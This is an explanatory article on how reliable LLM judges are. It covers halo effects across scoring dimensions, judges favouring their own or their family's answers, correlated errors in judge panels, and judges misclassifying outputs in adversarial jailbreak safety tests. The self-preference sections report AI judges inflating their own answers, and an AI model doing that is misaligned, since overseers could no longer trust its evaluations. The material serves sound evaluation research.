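A judge can be perfectly repeatable on a dimension without measuring it. Suppose it bases its grades for accuracy, safety and clarity on a single overall impression of each answer. All three grades will be stable, but if answer A beats answer B on all of them, the evaluator has learned only that A made the better overall impression.

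The correlation between two dimensions helps detect this, but random error lowers it, so it needs adjusting for how reliable each dimension is:

adjusted correlation = r₁₂ / √(r₁₁ × r₂₂)

Here r₁₂ is the observed correlation between the two dimensions, and r₁₁ and r₂₂ are their reliabilities. If both reliabilities are 0.80 and the observed correlation is 0.76, the adjusted correlation is 0.95. This means that the repeatable part of the judge's scores measures nearly the same thing on both dimensions.

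*When Judgment Becomes Noise* (Feuer, Tseng and colleagues, 2025) looked for overlap between scoring dimensions on Arena-Hard Auto, a benchmark of 500 difficult user requests. Four judges compared each system's answers with those of a baseline system on correctness, completeness, safety, conciseness and style, then gave an overall verdict. Most pairs of dimensions had a correlation above 0.93, even though the judges had instructions not to mix criteria.

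Feuer and colleagues conclude that the judges fail to tell the dimensions apart. But part of the overlap between dimensions may be real, because the systems ranged from OPT-125M, a tiny model from 2022, to GPT-4, and a much stronger system is likely to be better at almost everything. Separating these explanations requires comparing the judges' scores with human ratings of the same material.

*LLM Judges as Raters* (Sunkavalli, 2026) compared LLM judges with trained human raters on student essays. It measured halo, the tendency of a rater's general impression to influence separate grades, as the correlation between those grades that remains after accounting for the essay's quality. An initial comparison suggested that the LLM judges showed at least as much halo as the humans. But when both used the same scoring scheme, no judge showed more halo than the more halo-prone of the two humans.

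The choice of human raters for comparison also matters. Haldar, Cho and colleagues (2026) note in *LLM Judges Can Encode More About Summary Quality Than Their Scores Report* that SummEval's crowdworkers rated the four dimensions almost interchangeably, while its experts separated them. For a summary containing the words "camera camera camera", the experts' average scores were 5.0 for consistency and 1.7 for fluency, while the crowdworkers' averages were 3.2 and 2.8.

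Asking the judge to score one dimension at a time can reduce the overlap. In Sunkavalli's test, separate calls halved the halo effect. *Mitigating Rubric Interference in LLM Judges via On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026) describes a related problem, where the verdict on one criterion changes with the other criteria in the prompt. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) therefore uses separate calls by default. On Arena-Hard Auto, separate calls changed the scores substantially but mostly preserved the ranking of systems. An evaluator who has validated a judge in one format needs to check it again before using its scores from the other.

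### How much the dimensions explain

Even distinct dimensions may have little to do with the overall verdict. Feuer and colleagues measured the connection with a regression:

overall verdict = β₀ + β₁ × correctness + … + β₅ × style + error

They also fitted a version with squares and products of the dimension scores and kept whichever explained more of the variance.

| Judge | Variance in overall verdicts explained |
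|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 74% |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 55% |
| QwQ-32B, with reasoning | 48% |
| QwQ-32B, without reasoning | 39–40% |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B, with reasoning | 29% |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B, without reasoning | 10–13% |

*Towards Provably Unbiased LLM Judges via Bias-Bounded Evaluation* (2026) attributes the variance its regression leaves unexplained to factors outside the rubric. This claim is too strong, because the judges were instructed to weight the dimensions differently for each task, while the regression uses one set of weights for all tasks. Suppose correctness alone determines the judgment on half of the tasks and style alone determines it on the rest. If the two scores are uncorrelated and have equal variance, the regression explains only 50% of the variance, even though the judge followed its instructions perfectly.

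However, different weights cannot explain the lowest figures. Even if each of five uncorrelated dimensions alone decided a fifth of the tasks, the regression would explain 20%, and overlap between the dimensions would raise that number. Unusable replies are another possible cause. Without reasoning, 13% to 21% of DeepSeek's dimension scores could not be extracted, and the researchers' code recorded them as "no preference".

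The disconnect disappears once the verdicts become Elo-style ratings, and the ratings on the five dimensions then explain 99.8% of the variance in the overall ratings. Feuer and colleagues argue that this conversion hides the uncertainty in the verdicts. Averaging alone is enough to produce the effect. If 10% of the variance in single verdicts comes from real differences between systems and the rest is independent noise, averaging 500 verdicts per system raises that 10% to 98%.

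Averaging out noise is desirable when ranking systems, but the near-perfect fit does not show that the judge follows its rubric on individual answers. The 100% reached by the regression with squares and products is even less informative. That regression has 21 coefficients, and no set of systems had more than 12 members, so with one rating per system it would fit perfectly whatever the judge did.

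Overlap causes a different problem when a judge must choose a single category. *Agreeing on the Answer but Not the Reason* (2026) looked for the most common reasoning failure in 12 models. Its categories occurred together in 50.1% of failures, but the judge tested for them in a fixed order and assigned only one. Swapping two of the tests changed the leading category for 11 of the 12 models. Across all six possible orders, the share of failures assigned to the category that originally led varied by 50 percentage points.

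### High agreement on safety criteria

Raw agreement can also mislead on individual dimensions, especially when nearly every answer gets the same verdict. In *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories*, Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues (2026) had six judges assess GPT-4o-mini's responses to about 350 requests on six yes-or-no criteria. Most requests sought advice or automated decisions in areas such as finance, while 56 involved violence and other overt harms. The table shows agreement among the judges in English.

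| Criterion | Advice: raw agreement | Advice: alpha | Overt harm: raw agreement | Overt harm: alpha |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety | 74% | −0.04 | 92% | 0.60 |
| Helpfulness | 90% | 0.19 | 90% | 0.78 |
| Refusal | 99.8% | 0.40 | 95% | 0.90 |
| Warnings | 82% | 0.13 | 81% | 0.52 |
| Explanation | 77% | 0.54 | 77% | 0.52 |
| Cultural sensitivity | 85% | 0.19 | 54% | 0.03 |

On helpfulness, the judges agreed 90% of the time in both groups, but alpha was 0.19 for advice and 0.78 for overt harm. Judging by these figures, one label covered about 93% of the helpfulness verdicts on advice and about two thirds of those on overt harm. On advice, explanation had the second-lowest raw agreement but the highest alpha, because its verdicts were more varied.

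A judge can be perfectly consistent and still uninformative. The researchers translated the advice conversations into five other languages, and GPT-4o-mini's safety verdicts on responses it had written itself agreed 100% of the time across all six versions. But the verdict never varied, so alpha was undefined and the verdicts could not distinguish safer responses from less safe ones.

Alpha for safety was −0.04 because Claude Haiku 4.5 marked most of the advice as unsafe, on the grounds that a language model should not give it, while the other judges mostly passed it. If five judges passed everything and a sixth failed everything, pairs of judges would agree 67% of the time, but alpha would be −0.2. The judges disagreed about what "safe" means, and the study cannot show which interpretation people would share because it had no human gold labels.

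### When the judge is not the problem

Low agreement on a dimension can have causes other than a weak judge, as SummEval's fluency ratings show. Haldar and colleagues found an alpha of −0.42 between Gemma 3 and the experts on fluency, and −0.11 for Qwen 3.5. On the other three dimensions, both judges had alphas between 0.48 and 0.64. The rubric asked for text without formatting problems, but every SummEval summary is in lowercase, so the judges may have penalized all of them for something the experts ignored.

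The researchers then trained a simple classifier to predict the experts' fluency ratings from the judges' internal activations. Its alpha was 0.56 for Gemma and 0.60 for Qwen, which suggests that the activations contained information about fluency that was missing from the judges' grades. These alphas may be inflated, because summaries by the same systems and of the same articles appeared in both the training and test data.

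A mismatch between scales can have a similar effect. *A Closer Look into Automatic Evaluation Using Large Language Models* (2023) found that the fluency prompt released with G-Eval, a popular judging method, used a scale from 1 to 3, while people had used 1 to 5. Sheng and colleagues also judged with G-Eval, so this mismatch may account for part of the large fluency error before recalibration. Sometimes a few examples bring a judge's scores much closer to people's. In *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, Gemini Flash gave 1% of summaries a 5 for fluency when it was shown no examples and 68% when it was shown four. People gave a 5 to 88%.

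The criterion may be vague. Gupta and Kumar's prompt named each dimension without defining it, so a judge could easily take "consistency" to mean that a summary doesn't contradict itself. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* compared three papers that used LLM judges on SummEval's fluency criterion. One gave the original definition with irrelevant additions, one wrote its own, and one gave none. In the safety study, the same judge took "cultural sensitivity" to mean anything from mentioning cultural details to avoiding stereotypes. Dalerci and colleagues found that, when judging faithfulness to a source, GPT-4o-mini required the source to state a causal link explicitly, while Llama 3.3 accepted a reasonable inference. Both standards are defensible, so the rubric needs to specify which one applies.

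Human agreement also varies by dimension. *Rating Roulette* (2025) reports that agreement among SummEval's experts, measured by alpha, was 0.80 for consistency, 0.59 for fluency and 0.40 for relevance, so no judge should be held to the same agreement target on all three. In *Beyond N-Grams* (2025), annotators using SummEval's four dimensions showed almost no agreement and struggled to tell the dimensions apart. The researchers kept only coherence and consistency.

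If human graders disagree on a dimension, the evaluator should rewrite the criterion before replacing the judge. If they agree but give almost every answer the same grade, the test set needs more answers that are good or bad on that dimension. If they agree, their grades vary, and the judge has the same definition and scale but still ranks the answers differently, the judge is probably the problem. Until the cause is clear, the evaluator should leave that dimension out of any claim that A is better than B.

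## Dependence on the judge's model family

A judge can be reliable on every dimension and still favor systems from its own developer. A Claude model that tops a leaderboard with a Claude judge might not do so with a GPT or Gemini judge. Saying that a system ranks first regardless of the judge is an overclaim until someone has repeated the evaluation with a judge from another developer.

Self-preference is a judge's tendency to favor its own answers more than their quality warrants. Family preference is the same bias toward answers from related models, as when Qwen 2.5 72B favors Qwen 2.5 7B. A judge may also correctly pick its own or its family's answers because they are better, so the share of comparisons those answers win is not enough to show bias.

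### When the judge's own answer is better

Questions with checkable answers can help show whether a judge prefers its own answers because they are correct or because it is biased. Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*, had 11 open-weight models compare their own answers with those of seven other models. On math problems, Qwen2.5-72B preferred its own answer in 55% of comparisons. When it preferred its own answer and only one of the two was correct, its own was correct about 97% of the time.

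However, when Qwen's answer was wrong and the other was right, Qwen still chose its own 86% of the time. Both figures can be true because Qwen's answer was rarely the wrong one. Suppose exactly one of the two answers is right on each of 100 questions, and Qwen's is right on 96. If Qwen chooses its own answer on all 96 and on three of the other four, 96 of its 99 votes for itself are correct, or about 97%.

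Even a vote for its own wrong answer may not be self-preference. A judge that cannot solve a problem may be just as easily fooled by another model's wrong answer. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, tested this by replacing the judge's inferior answer with an equally inferior one from another model and keeping the better answer the same:

self-preference = P(judge picks its own inferior answer) − P(judge picks another model's inferior answer)

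On AlpacaEval, Qwen2.5-7B picked its own inferior answer 37.6% of the time, only 4.9 percentage points more often than it picked another model's inferior answer. In reproductions of four earlier studies, the judges' uncertainty accounted for about 90% of the measured self-preference on average, and about half of the results lost statistical significance.

A judge that overrates all models' bad answers equally, including its own, makes mistakes but gives itself no advantage. Among Qwen judges, the remaining self-preference was about zero or slightly negative up to 3 billion parameters, then rose to 4.9 points at 7 billion and 11.9 points at 32 billion. Finding little self-preference in small judges is therefore weak evidence that large ones have little.

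### Two ways to measure same-family lift

Most grading tasks have no answer key, so evaluators must look for bias in the verdicts themselves. *Who Judges Matters* did this with judges from four open-weight model families (Llama 3.1, Qwen 2.5, Gemma 2 and Yi 1.5). Each family's judge compared all six pairings of the families' answers to 194 prompts, in both orders, for 9,312 judgments in total. No judge graded its own output, so the study measured family preference.

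An answer scored 1 if it won in both orders and 0.5 if each answer won once. A judge's support for a family is the average score it gave that family's answers. Each comparison divides one point between two answers, so a judge's support for the four families always adds up to 2.

The Qwen judge gave Qwen 0.620 and the other three families an average of 0.460, so it seems to favor Qwen by 0.160. But the other three judges also scored Qwen's answers well, at 0.544 on average. The same-family lift is the difference between the Qwen judge's score for Qwen and that average, which is only 0.076.

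| Family | Own judge's support | Own judge's support for other families | Difference | Other judges' support for this family | Same-family lift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 0.620 | 0.460 | +0.160 | 0.544 | +0.076 |
| Gemma | 0.543 | 0.486 | +0.057 | 0.459 | +0.084 |
| Llama | 0.542 | 0.486 | +0.056 | 0.509 | +0.034 |
| Yi | 0.497 | 0.501 | −0.004 | 0.421 | +0.076 |

The first comparison mixes bias with quality because it compares Qwen's answers with other families' answers. Averaged over all four judges, Qwen's support was 0.563 and the other families' was 0.479. An impartial judge whose verdicts matched those averages would show a difference of 0.084, which equals the gap between Qwen's two figures. For Yi, the weakest family, the same judge would show a difference of −0.080, enough to cancel Yi's lift of 0.076 and make its judge look unbiased.

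In symbols, judge j's support for candidate family c is

P(j, c) = 0.5 + b_c + γ_jc

where b_c is how much better or worse than average the judges as a group find that family, and γ_jc is the extra support from this particular judge. For a judge and candidate of the same family, the first comparison equals 4/3 × (b + γ) and the second equals 4/3 × γ. The b terms cancel across the four families, so both comparisons give the same overall lift of 6.7 percentage points, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 8.4. They disagree only about which judges are biased.

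The second comparison is also imperfect. Judges that favor their own families give Qwen fewer points, so even an impartial Qwen judge appears to favor Qwen. Suppose the other three judges each give their own family nine extra points and take them equally from its three rivals. Qwen then loses three points with each of these judges, and an impartial Qwen judge shows a three-point lift. If the real judges behaved this way, the effect would account for 1.5 to 2.1 points of each family's lift. Removing it would reduce Llama's lift from 3.4 points to about 1.3, too little to distinguish from zero.

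### Quality, familiarity and the lift

To check whether quality could explain the lift, the researchers had people label 400 pairs of answers without knowing which models wrote them. Two annotators gave the same label to 266 pairs, with a modest kappa of 0.48. Adding the shared label to a regression changed the same-family coefficient only slightly, from 0.370 to 0.382. The researchers take this as evidence that the lift is not a response to quality.

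But the check could hardly have come out differently, because all four judges saw every pair and the human label for each pair was the same for all of them. Each answer came from the same family as exactly one judge, and a shared label cannot explain why one judge supported an answer more than the others. A more informative test would take the pairs on which the same-family judge disagreed with the rest and count how often people sided with it. Without that test, it remains possible that the Qwen judge is noticing real strengths in Qwen's answers that other judges miss.

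Any explanation has to involve something that differs between judges, such as how predictable the text is to each one. Language models assign a probability to each possible next token, or piece of a word. A typical token had a probability of about 50% when the judge read its own family's answers and about 25% when it read another family's. Accounting for this difference reduced the same-family coefficient by 61%, from 0.299 to 0.116.

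Familiarity may not cause 61% of the lift. Related models may have learned similar standards for a good answer, which would make each model's text both more predictable to the others and more likely to be rated highly by them. The calculation also used only the first 400 characters of each answer. Separating the causes would require changing how predictable an answer is while keeping its quality the same.

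### Comparing the lift with leaderboard gaps

The 6.7-point lift is larger than eight of the nine gaps between neighbors in the top ten of AlpacaEval 2.0, where the median gap is 1.09 points. The leaderboard's order could still be right. AlpacaEval measures win rates against a fixed baseline, so a lift changes the order of two neighbors only if the judge favors one more than the other.

Using several judges reduces the lift. If one of four equally weighted judges shares a family with a system, that system gains a quarter of the lift, or about 1.7 points, which is still more than the median gap.

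The size of the lift is also uncertain. All four families date from 2024, and the prompts were open-ended questions in English. Across 72 variations of the analysis, the overall lift ranged from 3.9 to 23.1 points. The main estimate may be too low. Swapping the order of the answers reversed 55% of the verdicts, and the study counted those pairs as ties, which hides any family preference in them.

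### The same test on newer models

Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, applied the same idea to eight newer models, two each from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Qwen. Each model answered 620 clinical questions from physicians and then ranked all eight anonymous answers. The lift is the average rank the other seven judges gave an answer minus the rank given by the model that wrote it.

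All eight judges ranked themselves higher than the other judges ranked them, by 1.22 places on average. Both sets of ranks in the table are calculated from the paper's win rates and lifts.

| Model | Wins according to its own judge | Rank from its own judge | Rank from other judges | Lift in places |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 99.4% | 1.0 | 2.0 | 0.97 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 93.7% | 1.4 | 3.7 | 2.22 |
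| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 73.7% | 2.8 | 4.1 | 1.24 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 59.8% | 3.8 | 4.5 | 0.65 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 89.5% | 1.7 | 4.7 | 2.94 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 56.8% | 4.0 | 4.7 | 0.68 |
| Qwen 3.5 122B | 30.2% | 5.9 | 6.6 | 0.73 |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 18.8% | 6.7 | 7.0 | 0.32 |

Most of Opus's wins match the other judges' verdicts, while Qwen 3.8 ranked its own weak answers slightly higher than the other judges did. Win rates alone would make Opus look like the most biased judge and Qwen 3.8 look unbiased. Opus's smaller lift doesn't show that it is a fairer judge than GPT-5.6 Sol, either. The other judges already ranked Opus at 2.0, so it could raise itself by only one place, and it nearly did.

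Opus had the best average rank by a wide margin, even without its own votes, but it did not rank first with GPT-5.6 Terra as the judge. An average of only 0.44 competitors finished above Terra's own answer under that judge, so no single rival can have beaten it on more than 44% of the questions, and Terra ranked first. Self-preference also affects the middle of the table. Sol was fourth on the full panel but falls behind Sonnet when each system's own vote for itself is excluded.

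Ansari and colleagues also found that judges ranked the two answers from their own model family 1.27 places higher than judges from other families did. They caution that this figure includes judges ranking their own answers. Those rankings make up only half of the cases, so the figure would be closer to 0.6 if judges had no preference for the related model's answers. The judges must have favored those answers too, by about 1.2 places if the average weights all cases equally.

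Hiding the authors' names did not prevent self-preference. On the same questions, the lift was 1.24 places with the names hidden and 1.15 with them visible. Removing the rubric also made little difference.

Comparing raw grades can reverse the apparent bias. On a five-point scale, Terra graded its own answers 0.75 points lower than the other judges did, but it ranked them much higher than they did. Terra probably graded all answers strictly, so evaluators should use ranks or adjust for each judge's overall strictness. The physicians' review was incomplete when the paper came out, so it remains unclear which judges were right.

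A judge may score models from its own family higher or lower than other judges do. In *Generating Constructive Feedback on Stories via Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a large Gemma judge gave a smaller Gemma model a win rate 3.8 points higher than other judges did. The same difference was +2.6 points for Llama and −2.8 points for Qwen. Evaluators therefore cannot subtract a standard amount from every score and have to measure the difference for their own judge and task.

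### Rescoring with an outside judge

Having every family judge every other takes many grading runs. A smaller check is to regrade the same answers with a judge from another developer. *Agent Seer* (Karumuri, Vemula and Lopes Pegna, 2026) did this for a program that writes test scenarios for AI agents from descriptions of the tools they can use. A Gemini model wrote scenarios for seven sets of tools, and another Gemini model graded them. A Qwen judge then regraded all 391 records.

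For correct use of tools, the average score hardly changed, and the two judges' scores on individual records correlated at 0.79. For coherence, the Qwen judge's scores were 0.16 lower on a scale from 0 to 1, the correlation was only 0.42, and a different set of tools came last. The claim about tool use therefore has better support than the claim about coherence.

The evidence on rankings is less clear. The paper reports rank correlations of 0.86 for tool use and 0.46 for coherence, but recalculating them from its published averages gives about 0.75 and 0.63. Even on tool use, the scenarios for Illustrator fell from fourth place to last. With only seven sets of tools, a rank correlation must reach about 0.79 to be significant at the 5% level.

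This test also cannot isolate family preference, because a Gemini model wrote every scenario. The lower coherence scores could mean that the Gemini judge favored its own family or that the Qwen judge was stricter overall. *User as Code* (2026), a study of memory systems for AI assistants, has the same limitation. Its ranking stayed the same when Claude Opus 4.7 replaced a Gemini judge, but every system used the same Gemini model to write its answers.

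Including systems from other families helps separate family preference from a difference in how strict the judges are. Suppose a Gemini judge gives a Gemini system 80 and a Claude system 75, while a Mistral judge gives them 72 and 71. The Claude system loses four points, which suggests that the Mistral judge is stricter. The Gemini system loses eight, and the extra four are a sign of family preference. A second judge from outside both families would help show whether those extra points came from the Gemini judge or from a quirk of the Mistral one.

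### Removing one judge at a time

Evaluators who already use a panel of judges can test for this dependence without new judgments by removing each judge in turn and recalculating the ranking. Oppenlaender and Silvennoinen (2026) did this in *AlienBench* for ten models that described imaginary creatures. Three judges, from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, checked ten features of each creature for departures from life on Earth, such as moving without legs.

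The three judges ranked the models similarly, and each judge's ranking correlated at 0.89 to 0.99 with the ranking from the other two. Four of the ten models shared a developer with a judge, and removing that judge lowered none of their ranks. Claude Opus 5.5 rose from fifth to fourth without the Claude judge. The judges answered specific yes-or-no questions, which may have limited the influence of their preferences.

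However, ranks are a crude way to detect family preference. GPT-6 Luna was already last, so it could not drop. Gemini 3.8 Flash led the next model by 0.36 points, and removing one of three judges takes away only a third of the extra points that judge gave. The Gemini judge could therefore have given Gemini 3.8 Flash a full extra point on the ten-point scale without the model's rank changing when that judge was removed. Reporting how much each score changed would be more informative.

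Those changes need a comparison too, because every system loses points when a lenient judge is removed. *DistressBench* (2026), which tests how models support people in crisis, had this problem because its top-ranked model, Muse Spark 1.2, is a Meta model, and the Meta judge was the most lenient of the three on the panel. The study therefore compared each model's loss with a baseline for the judge it removed. Muse Spark stayed first, and no model gained materially from having a judge by its own developer. Some of the 25 models moved by up to five places, which the paper attributes to the voting rule, since two remaining judges have to be unanimous.

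### Which rankings survive a change of judge

Large differences between systems usually remain when the judge changes. In *EnterpriseClawBench*, Zhong, Wang and colleagues (2026) graded 32 combinations of models and agent software on office tasks, first with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and then with other judges. Capable judges kept the strong systems near the top and the weak ones near the bottom, but the order in the middle changed, especially for visual work such as slides. The top combination used OpenAI's GPT-5.5, so family preference cannot explain why a Claude judge ranked it first.

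Rankings of similar systems are less reliable. *Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026) compared the rankings from one Gemini and three Claude judges. On Arena-Hard, the Gemini judge disagreed with the Claude Sonnet judges about how to order 18% to 29% of system pairs. Only the Gemini judge ranked Gemini 2.5 Pro above Qwen3-235B. This could be family preference, but the result was sensitive to answers that had been cut off. On AlpacaEval, the judges disagreed on only about 2% to 7% of pairs, so rankings that are stable for one set of systems and questions may not be stable for another.

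An evaluator can claim that a system ranks first regardless of the judge only if it leads under every judge tested, and the claim covers only those judges. If the system leads on average when judges from its own model family are excluded, the evaluator can say that it ranks first on average among judges from other families. If systems with adjacent ranks swap places when the judge changes, the evaluator should report them as tied or collect human labels.

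A ranking can also stay the same under a different judge and still be wrong, because judges from different families can make the same mistakes. In Zhong and colleagues' study, Claude and GPT judges' scores for visual work had a correlation of 0.87, but on a sample of 24 visual outputs, the Claude judge's scores had a correlation of −0.26 with people's scores.

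## Agreement among several judges

Many evaluators ask several judges for a verdict and go with the majority. But if the judges tend to make the same mistakes, they will also agree on wrong verdicts. In that case, a pass from three judges is not enough to conclude that an answer is good, even if the judges come from different developers.

### When a majority vote helps

The case for voting goes back to the Marquis de Condorcet, who published his jury theorem in 1785. If each of three judges gives the correct pass/fail verdict with probability p, and their errors are independent, the majority is right with probability

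p³ + 3p²(1 − p)

If three judges make errors independently and each is right with probability p, their majority is right with probability p³ + 3p²(1 − p). The first term covers the items that all three get right, and the second covers those that exactly two get right. When each judge is right 80% of the time, the majority is right 89.6% of the time. But when each is right only 40% of the time, the majority is right 35.2% of the time, which is worse than a single judge.

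The errors also have to fall on different items. If three judges are wrong on exactly the same items, their majority is no more accurate than any one of them. Error correlation, r, measures how far a panel is from independence. For two judges that are each wrong on a share e of items,

r = (share that both get wrong − e²) / (e(1 − e))

Suppose two judges are each wrong on 200 of 1,000 items. If their errors are independent, both will be wrong on about 40 items, and the correlation between their errors, r, is 0. If both are wrong on 56 items, r is 0.1, and if both are wrong on 152, r is 0.7.

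The average r over all pairs of judges gives the effective number of votes in a panel of K judges:

effective votes = K / (1 + (K − 1)r)

A panel of judges is equivalent to the number of independent judges whose average error would have the same random variation. If r is the correlation between judges' errors, three judges are equivalent to 2.5 independent judges when r is 0.1 and to 1.25 when r is 0.7. Adding more judges cannot bring the number up to 1/r, so when r is 0.7, even a hundred judges are equivalent to fewer than 1.43 independent ones.

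The table shows three judges that are each right 80% of the time. The last two columns use a model of shared errors explained below.

| r | Effective votes | How often two judges agree | Majority is right | Unanimous verdict is right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 68% | 89.6% | 98.5% |
| 0.1 | 2.5 | 71% | 87.1% | 96.6% |
| 0.7 | 1.25 | 90% | 80.5% | 84.7% |
| 1 | 1 | 100% | 80.0% | 80.0% |

The judges agree more as r rises, so the panel looks more convincing while its votes are worth less.

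The majority's accuracy depends on more than the number of effective votes. *Unanimously Bullish* (2026), a study of trading signals from three language models, points out that it also depends on how often all three are right together. If r is 0.7 and each judge is 80% accurate, the majority could be right from 75% to 85% of the time. Its accuracy is lowest when errors tend to fall on exactly two judges at once, because two wrong votes are enough to win.

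### The jury experiment

*When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (Yang, Hou and Yang, 2026), the audit of judge upgrades described in the first section, also tested juries. It ran one judge several times on each item, at a temperature of 0.7 so that the votes could differ, and took the majority verdict.

They estimated r from the table of votes with an intraclass correlation, which is high when the votes on any one item are nearly all right or nearly all wrong. They then predicted each jury's accuracy in two ways, first assuming independent errors and then letting the chance of a correct vote vary between items. In the second prediction, that chance follows a beta distribution with parameters ps and (1 − p)s, where p is the judge's accuracy and s = 1/r − 1. The chance is about the same for every item when r is close to 0. As r approaches 1, the judge becomes almost certain to be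 right on some items and wrong on the others, so asking it again changes little.

On LLMBar, a set of 419 deliberately tricky comparisons, r was 0.94 to 0.97 for the Qwen3 judges and 0.66 to 0.71 for the MiniMax judges. Five votes from the Qwen3 judges were therefore equivalent to about one independent vote, and five from the MiniMax judges were equivalent to 1.3 to 1.4. The table shows the median gap between predicted and observed accuracy.

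| Prediction | LLMBar | PandaLM |
|---|---|---|
| Assuming independent errors | 7.8 points | 9.3 points |
| Corrected for r | 0.8 points | 0.4 points |

The independence formula predicts that a jury of five will be right 81% of the time if each vote is right 68% of the time, which is roughly Qwen3-32B's accuracy on LLMBar. With an r of 0.95, the corrected formula predicts about 68%, the same as for a single vote.

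The corrected prediction uses an r estimated from the same jury votes it predicts, so its small error shows that the model describes those votes well, which is easier than forecasting votes on new items. High correlations are also expected from repeated runs of one judge. A judge that always repeats its verdict has an r of 1, so these values are close to a measure of test-retest reliability.

Yang and colleagues also built juries of judges from different model families. These juries were less accurate than they would have been if the judges' errors were independent, so mixing families did not remove the correlation between errors.

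### Panels from different developers

Two other studies measured error correlation in mixed panels. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) tested nine models from seven families on MNLI and SNLI, where the models decided whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The gold label was the majority view of 100 people. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 on pairs of answers.

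| Panel | Items | r | Effective votes | Single judge | Majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nine judges | MNLI | 0.39 | 2.2 | 71.8% (best) | 72.0% |
| Nine judges | SNLI | 0.35 | 2.4 | 84.2% (best) | 77.7% |
| Nine judges | RewardBench | 0.44 | 2.0 | 95.5% (best) | 92.7% |
| Three judges | RewardBench | 0.56 | 1.4 | 92% (average) | 93.3% |
| Three judges | PKU-SafeRLHF | 0.60 | 1.4 | 71% (average) | 68.0% |

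On MNLI, nine independent judges with the same individual weaknesses would have reached about 94%, 22 points more than the real panel. The best single judge matched or beat the panel on every dataset Kohli tried, but an evaluator needs gold labels to know which judge is best. The nine judges averaged 67.5% on MNLI, so the panel still did better there than a randomly picked judge would on average.

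In that study, the judges were right 90.9% of the time when all nine agreed and 63.1% of the time when at least one dissented. Independent judges would have been wrong on about one unanimous item in 5,000, but these judges were wrong on one in 11.

Choosing judges from different developers helped little. In the study by Hossain and colleagues, the average r on RewardBench was 0.42 for strong judges from different developers and 0.40 for pairs of Gemini judges. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, found a similar pattern when they tested 71 models on multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% for random guesses. The errors of more accurate models overlapped more, even across developers. Shared errors also distort grades, because a judge that shares a system's mistake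 will mark the mistake as correct.

A panel with more effective votes can still be less accurate. Hossain and colleagues combined six strong judges with five weaker ones that made largely different errors. The panel of 11 had 3.8 effective votes, but its majority verdict was right 91.5% of the time on RewardBench, less often than that of a panel of three with 1.4 effective votes.

Wrong gold labels can make error correlation look higher than it is, because judges that correctly reject a bad label are all marked wrong on the same item. Suppose three judges match the labels 92% of the time and their real errors are independent. If 5% of the labels are wrong, the measured r is 0.56, the same as for the three strong judges on RewardBench. Hossain and colleagues found that flipping up to 10% of the labels barely changed r, but they tested weaker judges, which made so many errors of their own that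 a few bad labels made little difference.

Checking unanimous errors by hand can help separate bad labels from real mistakes. *LLMs as a Jury* (2026) had four models from different families solve problems and used their agreement to check the answers. The models were unanimously wrong on none of 530 math problems and on six of 198 hard science questions. Two of the six were not genuine shared errors. In the other four, the models had all relied on the same convention or rule of thumb.

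A rubric can also cause judges to err together. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* found that LLM judges repeated nearly all the confident errors of JEV, a different kind of judge model. This may be because human raters followed conventions missing from the rubric. If so, adding more judges with the same rubric would only repeat the error.

Giving each judge different information may work better than giving each a different model. *Measuring Public Participation in Local Government* (2026) classified speakers at council meetings with three methods that used the same model but different inputs. Between 24% and 30% of each method's errors were unique to it, and the majority vote was right 87.7% of the time, more often than any single method.

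Correlated votes also make comparisons between systems look more certain than they are. If ten judges each compare 100 pairs of answers, there are 1,000 votes but only 100 pairs. The correct significance test treats each pair as one observation, because votes on the same pair are related. Hossain and colleagues tested many such samples from one part of RewardBench. The result was significant in 52% of samples when each pair counted as one observation, and in 79% when every vote was treated as independent.

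### Agreement in adversarial safety tests

Judges are especially likely to fail together on material unlike what they were validated on. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (Schwinn et al., 2026) examines adversarial safety tests, in which researchers try to get a model to comply with harmful requests. A judge decides which attempts succeeded, and the attack's score is the share that did.

In one study, researchers put 100 requests from HarmBench, a standard set of harmful requests, to four open-weight models, both directly and with several automated attacks. People then labeled 6,642 answers that one judge had flagged as harmful, and considered only 1,437 (22%) harmful. Attacks that make many attempts benefit most from such false alarms, because each attempt is another chance to trigger one.

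Four other safety judges then graded the labeled answers. On a subset with equal numbers of harmful and harmless answers, their average accuracy was close to the 50% expected from guessing, though the paper reports it as 57% in one place and 53% in another. Accuracy also varied with the model that wrote the answers. For direct requests, one judge was right on 45% of answers from Llama 3.1 8B and 58% of those from a larger Gemma model. Changing the judges' cutoff scores would not have solved the problem, because their underlying scores barely separated harmful answers from harmless ones.

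These figures describe the judges' accuracy only on answers that the screening judge had flagged, because people labeled only those. The screening removed most of the obvious refusals and kept harmless answers that one judge had already misclassified, so any judge with similar weaknesses was bound to do badly. Some of the disagreement may also come from definitions, because the human labelers counted partial compliance as harmful even if the instructions would not have worked.

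To test whether agreement tracked correctness, the researchers computed a concordance score for each answer:

concordance = 1 + p log₂ p + (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

The agreement score is 1 when the judges are unanimous about whether an answer is harmful and 0 when they split evenly. The average score for each request had no clear relationship with accuracy. On several requests, the judges were almost unanimous and usually wrong.

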